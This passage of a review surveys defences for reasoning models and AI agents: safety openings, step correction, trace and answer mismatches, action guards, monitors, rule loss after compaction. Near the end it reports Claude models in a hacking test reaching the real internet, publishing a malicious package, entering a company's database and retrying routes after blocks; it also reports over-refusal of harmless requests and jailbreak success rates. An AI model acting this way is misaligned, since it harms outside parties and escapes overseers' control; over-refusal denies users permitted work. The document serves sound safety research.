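As a remedy, they fine-tuned the model on the 700 examples with the largest drop, out of about 40,000. For a distilled 8-billion-parameter model, this reduced harmful answers on WildJailbreak, a set of attack prompts, from 19% to 6%. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge and reasoning test, fell from 42.7% to 41.7%. Training on the full set reduced harmful answers to 2% but lowered accuracy to 40.7%. Although the examples were chosen by the size of the drop, training on them changes the model's weights and can affect every part of the trace.

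### A safety statement at the start

*SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to begin its reasoning about harmful requests with "Let's think about safety first". The training covers only these eight tokens and leaves the rest of the reasoning unconstrained. Training the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way took a minute and a half.

| Trained opening | Harmful answers, BeaverTails (%) | MATH500 (%) | AIME24 (%) |
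|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 90.4 | 53.3 |
| "Let's think about safety first" | 7.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 |
| States that the request is harmful | 2.7 | 47.6 | 30.0 |
| Refuses for safety reasons | 2.0 | 75.8 | 36.7 |

The blunter openings made the model somewhat safer but often led it to abandon harmless math problems. Even SafePath lowered this model's MATH500 score by six points, though it lowered a distilled Qwen model's score by only 0.4. SafePath also reduced the success rate of attack prompts refined by another model from 95.0% to 26.3% on the Llama model.

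Jeung and colleagues also inserted a safety statement into the reasoning trace without any training. Harmfulness scores were 18 to 30 points lower with the statement at the start of the trace than at the end. This supports applying safety constraints early, but the statement's wording also differed between the two positions.

Training on the opening produced a constraint that could also act later in the trace. The model repeated the phrase 1.7 times per trace on plainly harmful requests and more than eight times under the refined attacks, compared with 0.2 times on mathematics problems.

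Mathematics scores also miss an important cost. Ri and colleagues inserted the statement without training and counted how often the models refused harmless requests.

| Model | Complied with harmful requests, before → after (%) | Refused harmless requests, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 → 68.2 | 6.0 → 13.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 → 30.7 | 21.2 → 49.1 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 → 31.9 | 38.5 → 71.9 |
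| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 → 22.5 | 44.9 → 48.8 |

For Phi, the statement prevented 15 harmful answers per hundred harmful requests and caused 33 extra refusals per hundred harmless ones. Inserting safety phrases during the reasoning instead gave almost the same result for Phi, with 33.3% compliance and 70.4% refusal. Both methods also reduced how often the models changed sides in ways that affected the answer, so they seem to have made the models more cautious rather than better at weighing requests.

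### Correcting unsafe steps

A more selective constraint acts only when a reasoning step looks unsafe. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeThink, which does this during generation, without training the model. A separate safety model scores each step. If the score is too low, SafeThink discards the step, adds "Wait, think safely", and has the model write the step again.

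The tests covered six models that reason about images and text. For one of them, R1-Onevision, attack success on a set of harmful image-and-text requests fell from 69.1% to 5.7%, while accuracy on MathVista, a visual mathematics test, barely changed, from 65.2% to 65.0%. With the phrase, choosing the safer of two alternative steps was enough to bring the average score up to the threshold, but without it even 20 alternatives were too few. Replacing the phrase with "Wait, think again" did not work.

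Ghosal and colleagues then allowed corrections only in the first few steps. Attack success fell steeply when they allowed corrections in the first one to three steps, and allowing them in more steps barely reduced it further, so early correction was enough for these attacks. They did not test correction that starts later, or an attack that introduces the harmful goal partway through.

Recovery training builds the correction into the model's weights. Peng and colleagues' method, RECAP, starts some training runs from another model's flawed reasoning and rewards the model for reaching a good answer anyway. The supplied reasoning is unsafe for harmful requests and overcautious for harmless ones. Peng and colleagues report that, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, RECAP raised safety against jailbreaks by an average of 21 percentage points and reduced unnecessary refusals, while preserving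 mathematical ability. The trained models also revised their reasoning midway more often.

Another model's mistakes may differ from the ones a model makes itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, therefore collect the model's own:

1. A guard model labels every token of the trace as safe or unsafe.
2. If two consecutive tokens are unsafe, the program cuts the trace at the first unsafe token and stores the part up to there.
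3. Later training runs start from the stored text, and the model receives a reward if its final answer is safe.
4. New examples gradually replace the oldest, so that training keeps up with the model's current errors.

They compared this with RECAP and with DAPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that rewards the final answer and starts from the prompt alone. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B.

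| Training | Safe answers, WildJailbreak (%) | Safe answers, Fortress (%) | Harmless requests answered, XSTest (%) | MATH500 (%) | AIME24 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 48.9 | 98.8 | 91.6 | 60.0 |
| DAPO | 82.8 | 62.7 | 98.5 | 91.7 | 60.0 |
| RECAP | 80.2 | 62.5 | 96.2 | 91.8 | 62.1 |
| Self-ReSET | 95.1 | 77.2 | 96.4 | 91.8 | 62.3 |

All three methods reward only the answer, so the gain from Self-ReSET comes mainly from where training runs begin. None of them reduced mathematical ability. On a distilled Llama model, RECAP came much closer to Self-ReSET, with 93.0% safe answers on WildJailbreak compared with 94.6%. Zhang and colleagues also found that their models recovered about equally well from short and long stretches of unsafe reasoning. But against H-CoT, an attack that disguises the harmful goal within plausible reasoning, the two Self-ReSET models they tested gave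 safe answers in only 23.5% and 37% of cases.

### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

Training on the final answer alone can make answers much safer while leaving harmful material in the reasoning trace. This matters whenever users can read the trace, which they always can when they run the model themselves. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) measured how often only one of the two, the trace or the answer, was safe. A trace counted as safe if it contained a sentence that acknowledged the harm and turned away from it, or if a guard model classified the whole trace as harmless.

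The reasoning trace and final answer disagreed in 26.2% of one distilled Qwen model's responses to a standard set of harmful requests, but never in GPT-OSS-20B's responses. The rate usually rose when an attacker wrote the opening of the trace. Zhou and colleagues call the mismatch deceptive, although it does not by itself show that the model intended to mislead.

Their method, SARA, rewards the trace as well as the answer:

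R = ½R_trace(1 − k/N) + ½R_answer

R_trace and R_answer are safety scores from 0 to 1, N is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the number of sentences before the first one in which the model recognises the harm and turns away. If k is 5 and N is 20, the trace receives three quarters of its possible reward. The table shows results for a distilled Qwen3 model when an attacker wrote the opening. The last two columns give the model's ordinary accuracy.

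| Method | Traces that recognise the harm (%) | Safe answers (%) | Trace and answer agree (%) | GSM8K, mathematics (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 53.4 | 87.9 | 66.8 | 85.4 | 61.0 |
| SafePath | 27.2 | 81.5 | 47.9 | 83.5 | 59.0 |
| RECAP | 57.8 | 99.4 | 70.9 | 86.1 | 62.3 |
| SARA | 75.1 | 97.4 | 85.3 | 86.3 | 61.7 |

SafePath did worse than no protection here, probably because the attacker's text occupied the place where its safety statement belongs. RECAP gave the safest answers, but more than a quarter of its responses still combined a safe part with an unsafe one. SARA roughly halved that share but scored two points lower on answer safety.

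Much of this benefit remains without the bonus for early recognition. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded only the safety of the whole trace, 99.4% of answers were safe, and the reasoning and answer agreed in 84.4% of cases. In this test, constraining the reasoning made answers as safe as constraining the answers directly did.

Mismatches between the reasoning trace and the answer may account for only a minority of failures. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) report that mismatches made up about 15% of failures in models they had trained to explain refusals. Their method weights the trace and the answer separately in training, so that the more harmful part receives the larger correction.

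### Early plans and later reversals

The opening of a trace can set the plan, much as the first sampling steps set the layout of an image. A single sentence sometimes decided the outcome in Yamaguchi and colleagues' tests, and SafeThink needed to act only in the first few steps. But a trace, like any other text from a language model, can still change direction later. A model can therefore recover late, as with Self-ReSET, or fail late, as in the drop that Yin and colleagues found. A constraint that stops after the opening cannot prevent these late failures.

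The layout of a half-finished image is also fairly easy to see, while the wording of a trace can mislead a reader. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to opposite outcomes, and most changes of side in Ri and colleagues' traces had no significant effect on the answer. The relevant information is still in the text, since the model computes each new token from the prompt and everything written so far. But a guard that judges the text by its apparent meaning may correct a harmless sentence or miss one that affects the outcome.

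A more dependable check is to sample several answers from the unfinished trace, as Ri and colleagues did, and count how many are harmful. This is practical in research, but repeating it throughout every trace would be slow and expensive for a service.

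## Checks on plans, actions and whole runs of an agent

Any tool call in an agent's run, such as a command to an email program or a database, can do harm. Developers can check the user's request, the agent's plan, each action before it runs, the history so far together with the next action, or the finished run. Later checks can use more information but prevent less harm.

### A private file and an email

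Suppose an agent may read a company's salary file and send email, but must not email anything it learned from the file. A user asks it to settle a payroll question with an outside accountant, and the agent takes four actions.

| Action | Rule applied to each action alone | Rule that remembers the history |
|---|---|---|
| Read the salary file | Allows it | Allows it and marks the contents as private |
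| Write a summary of the file | Allows it | Allows it and marks the summary as private |
| Email the accountant to propose a meeting | Allows it | Allows it |
| Email the accountant the summary | Allows it | Blocks it |

A rule that checks each action separately can't take earlier actions into account. If it allows an agent to read a private salary file and to send email, it also allows the agent to do one after the other. Banning either action would stop legitimate work. Searching each email for salary figures wouldn't show whether a figure came from the private file or from a public job advertisement.

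The history rule depends on knowing what counts as the same data. A program can easily track a copied file, but once a language model has read the file, anything it writes could contain the information in other words. The rule would block the harmless email about the meeting if it marked everything the model wrote from then on, but would let the summary through if it marked only exact copies.

### What each check can see

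| Check on | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The user's words | Anything the agent later finds or decides |
| The plan | The intended steps together | Steps the agent adds or changes later |
| Each action | The exact call and the current state | Harm that builds up over several actions |
| The history and the next action | Everything up to this point | The outcome of the next action |
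| The finished run | Everything, including outcomes | Nothing in principle, but the actions have already happened |

The request in the example looks innocent, but a plan check can catch the problem if the plan mentions both the file and the email's contents. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a guard that repeats the plan check before every tool call. The guard can let the call proceed, send the agent feedback so that it revises the plan, or make the agent refuse.

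The last two rows of the table differ mainly in timing. The step-level guard in *AgentDoG2* (2026) reads the history and the proposed action, and has to decide before the action's effects are known. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) instead recommends one check of the whole run just before the agent replies to the user, partly because checking every call adds up to a long delay. This final check can stop the agent from showing the user something harmful, but by then the accountant would already have the summary.

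False alarms also add up over a run. If a check wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, it interrupts 63% of harmless 100-action runs. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) attributes false alarms less to inaccurate detectors than to unclear boundaries between safe and unsafe data. *AgentTrust* (2026) faults general text filters for classifying a command that erases a disk by the surrounding words rather than by the fact that it can't be undone.

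### Guards on a household robot

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a simple language for rules on single actions. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping or asking the user. For example, when a robot is about to pour water, one rule checks whether the target is allowed to get wet and stops the robot if it is not. In the paper's tests, such rules eliminated hazardous actions in all ten categories of household danger, while the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

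An outside test was much less favourable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, attached several guards to the same simulated robot, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its planner. They used 300 safe instructions and 300 dangerous ones, which they disguised with five kinds of attack. The table shows guards that read only text. Llama Guard is a language model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe, and RoboSafe uses a language model to reason about every action.

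| Guard | Checks | Attacks without any intervention (%) | Attacks that ended in harm (%) | Safe tasks interrupted (%) | Run time, no guard = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.7 | – | 1 |
| Llama Guard | The request | 40.0 | 20.1 | 2.7 | About 1 |
| Llama Guard | The plan | 44.4 | 21.2 | 21.7 | About 1 |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 80.5 | 35.6 | 3.4 | 1.03 |
| RoboSafe | Each action | 7.2 | 5.8 | 91.0 | 4.45 |

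The two studies drew on the same collection of household tasks, so the difference probably comes largely from the rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun wrote theirs by hand from detailed descriptions of the risks in the test. When they had a language model write the rules instead, those rules caught only 71% of the household hazards.

According to the robot study, RoboSafe's harm rate is low because it runs just before each action. But AgentSpec runs at the same point and missed most attacks. RoboSafe also intervened in 91% of safe tasks and 93% of attacks, so it barely distinguished safe tasks from attacks.

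Llama Guard gives a cleaner comparison because only its position changed. On average, moving it from the request to the plan left the harm rate about the same but caused eight times as many false alarms. The effect varied by attack. The move reduced the share of missed attacks from 67% to 48% when the attacker rewrote the instruction in innocent language, but increased it from 15% to 41% when another model refined the prompt over several rounds.

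Earlier checks also stopped runs sooner. The runs that Llama Guard stopped took 2–6% as long as an unguarded run when it read the request and 30–88% as long when it read the plan. Those that AgentSpec stopped took 51–115% as long. Its checks took almost no time, but the robot had already finished planning and carried out some of its actions by the time AgentSpec stopped it.

When Wang and colleagues also gave Llama Guard the robot's camera image at the request stage, it missed 54% of attacks instead of 40%. They suggest that ordinary household objects in the image made it more likely to judge an attack safe.

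### Rules that use the history

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a guard called Agent-C for rules about the order of actions. A shop's policy, for instance, may require the agent to confirm a customer's identity before it looks up an order. Agent-C then works as follows:

1. It records every tool call and its result.
2. When the agent proposes a new call, it adds the call to a copy of the record.
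3. A logic solver checks whether the extended record still satisfies every rule, and looks up facts in the shop's database if necessary.
4. If it does, the call runs. Otherwise the agent has to generate a different call.

The order lookup should be allowed only if an earlier identity check succeeded and the customer it identified owns the order. The same kind of rule could handle the salary file if the record showed which data each email contained.

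The tests used simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The table gives results for the shop with Qwen3-32B, an open model, but the run times are averages over both the shop and the airline. DynaGuard is a language model that judges each call against the written policy.

| Guard | Runs that followed the policy (%) | Tasks completed within the policy (%) | Time per task (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
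| None | 37.7 | 25.5 | 333 |
| DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 494 |
| AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 409 |
| Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 480 |

Agent-C reaches 100% by design, because it never runs a call that breaks its rules. Like the barrier functions that keep a robot from hitting obstacles, it guarantees only what the developer has defined exactly. The increase in completed tasks is more informative, although part of it comes from the scoring, which gives no credit for tasks completed by breaking the policy. Rejecting a call also gives the agent a chance to find a permitted one. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec completed slightly more than Agent-C with the same model (38.7% compared with 35.8%).

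More capable models also broke the rules. In 17 shop tasks with a dishonest customer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden goal in 29% of runs without a guard and in none with Agent-C.

When developers cannot write exact rules, they train a model to judge the next action in context. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained its model on pairs of runs with the same history, in which one run continues safely and the other takes a risky action. On two sets of agent tasks, the model reduced the average attack success rate by 77.3% and the agents' usefulness by 2.8 points. Besides passing or blocking an action, *DreamGuard* (2026) can put it on hold when the evidence is weak or when risk has built up over several harmless-looking steps.

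Blocking can also end useful work. In 55 of 300 runs in *AgentGuard* (2026), a coding agent with learned guards left out harmless work it could still have done. The guards had usually worked as intended, but the agent gave up instead of continuing with the safe parts of the task.

### When the alarm comes

Most tests record whether a monitor flags a bad run, but not when. In *StepShield* (2026), Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues marked the step at which each bad run first departs from its task. They used language models to generate the runs, based on 127 patterns of real security incidents. The table covers 108 bad runs and 108 matching harmless ones. An alarm counts as timely if it comes at the first bad step or within the next three steps.

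| Monitor | Bad runs flagged (%) | Harmless runs flagged (%) | Timely alarms, as a share of flagged bad runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1 | 77.8 | 23 |
| 23 types of behavioural rule | 24.1 | 25.0 | 8 |
| Language model judging each step | 95.4 | 5.6 | 89 |
| Text patterns first, language model if unsure | 75.9 | 44.4 | 40 |

The text patterns were no better at timing alarms than choosing a step at random, which would be timely 24% of the time. On average they raised the alarm five steps before anything had gone wrong, which would have stopped legitimate work. Felicia and colleagues call this the "Forensics Trap", though the name suggests alarms that come too late. Running the patterns before the language model to save money also worsened the better monitor's results.

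Even the language model would raise many false alarms in practice. If 8.1% of runs are bad, as in the study's larger collection, about 40% of the model's alarms would be false.

An alarm counts as timely even if it comes three steps after an agent deletes a database, which is a generous standard for an action that nobody can reverse. But the language model's typical delay was zero steps. These runs are also tidier than real logs, so the monitor may do worse on real agents.

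### Code that gets worse with each revision

When an agent repeatedly revises its own work, a safe first version does not guarantee that later versions are safe. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten pieces of code in which experts and analysis tools had found no security flaws. They used four kinds of request to ask GPT-4o to improve each piece over ten successive rounds, without human review between rounds.

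The code contained an average of 2.1 flaws per sample after the first round, 4.7 in rounds 3–7 and 6.2 in rounds 8–10. Requests for new features introduced 158 distinct flaws, requests for speed 124, vague requests to "improve" the code 67, and requests for better security 38. In one series, the model removed a check on memory limits in the first round to make the code faster. Later rounds built on this version and added more dangerous shortcuts.

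Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) found in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* that checking the code after every round can fail. They used a static analyser, a program that searches code for known patterns of flaws, and rejected any revision that added one. The share of series with hidden damage, such as deleted safety checks, rose from 12.5% without the analyser to 20.8% with it. If both figures come from the 96 series that the study describes, the difference is only eight series, so chance may explain part of the increase.

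The analyser misses such damage because a removed safety check often matches none of its patterns. Detecting the damage requires information about what came before, as in the email example. The researchers therefore recorded the parts of the code that matter for security and rejected any revision that removed them, failed the tests or changed too much at once. This reduced hidden damage to 2.1%.

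### Rules that disappear from a long run

An agent can also lose the rule itself during a long run. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software regularly replaces the older part of the conversation with a short summary, a step called compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of ordinary work, and then a request that would break the rule.

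Across seven models and nine rules, no agent broke its rule while it could see the full history. After the history was compacted into a summary, agents broke the rule in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received it. Among 405 compacted histories, agents broke the rule in 38% of the cases where the summary omitted it and in none where the summary kept it.

In further tests, GLM-5.1 followed the rule in a long history without compaction, so length does not explain the violations. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary left it out, and followed it again when Chen put it back. The loss also depended more on the model that wrote the summary than on the model that acted on it.

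Compaction mostly affected rules that the model could not have learned in training. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general norms, such as not disclosing personal data. The effect also depended on where the rule was. Violations rose by 50 points when it was in a user's message and by 45 when it was in the agent's stored memory, but did not rise when it was in the system message (the developer's standing instructions), which the software kept in full.

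The simplest remedy is to copy the rule back into the context after every compaction. This reduced violations to zero and took about 47 tokens. A better summary prompt may also help. One prompt reproduced in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) lists the current state, next steps and lessons learned as things to include, but does not mention rules. OpenAI's prompt for its coding agent Codex, which appears in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), explicitly lists constraints and user preferences. Chen used very short summaries, and agents broke the rules less often when summaries could be longer.

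### A false assumption at the start

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four real cases in which a constraint failed at set-up and the agent did not make up for it. Anthropic was testing how well its Claude models could hack. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

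Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action. By the 70th, it had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, and it succeeded at around the 1,400th. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One exposed login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

The model had plenty of evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic showed the results of its actions, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described only 1% of the results as coming from real systems. It usually dismissed the evidence as part of an elaborate simulation.

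The researchers replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the internet was real. The model then said that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it took the risky action just as often. When it received an explicit message that the host was on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by the original route.

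A reminder of the limits also became less effective quickly. When it came immediately before the model's next action, 90% of replays stopped, but with three turns in between, only 40% did. This differs from the loss in compaction because the instruction was still in the text. Chen's agents obeyed a visible rule even after much unrelated work, but they were not already following a plan that broke it. A rule that remains in the context may still need repeating just before a dangerous action.

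Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the organisers had permission. An internal research model stopped after it recognised a real company's name, but it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to end the task after breaking its own target, but the command did not work.

Anthropic then tested which of its existing safeguards would have caught the first three cases.

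| Check | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request: filter for hacking | Blocks at the start | Blocks at the start | Blocks at the start |
| Each action before it runs | Blocks 66% of actions | Blocks 55% | Blocks 7% |
| Record of the run, afterwards | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags about 50% | Flags the run only because the model admitted the harm |

The request filter would have stopped everything, but only because the task was hacking. It would also stop every legitimate test of this kind, so the company does not use it in such tests. The check on each action did well in two cases, although Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different route after a block. The check did poorly on the research model, probably because the attack looked like an ordinary exercise.

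The monitor with the most information, which read the whole record, missed the worst case because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about half of the actions. A monitor that reads an agent's explanation can therefore repeat the agent's mistake. Anthropic reports that newer monitors, built to detect escapes from a test environment, catch these cases reliably.

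### How agents differ from image generators

A developer can repair or discard a half-finished image before anyone sees it, but an agent's intermediate steps can already affect other people. Agent-C can make a model rewrite a tool call, much as SafeThink makes a model rewrite an unsafe reasoning step, but only before the call runs. After that, the agent can sometimes restore a file from a backup, but it cannot take back a password or a salary list that someone has read.

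Unlike an image generator, an agent also has no fixed number of steps, so nobody can say beforehand which steps make up "the first fifth of the run". Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions on its permitted target before it found the real company. A guard that acted only early in the run would have switched off long before the danger arose, and nobody could have known in advance when to switch it on again.

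The steps of an agent's run are also less alike than sampling steps. Each sampling step removes some noise, while one tool call may list the files in a folder and the next may delete them. How strict a check should be therefore depends more on the action's consequences than on its position in the run. A quick rule may be enough for reading a public page. A slower check that takes the run's history into account is easier to justify before the agent publishes, deletes or sends something, or makes a payment, because it may be the last chance to prevent harm.
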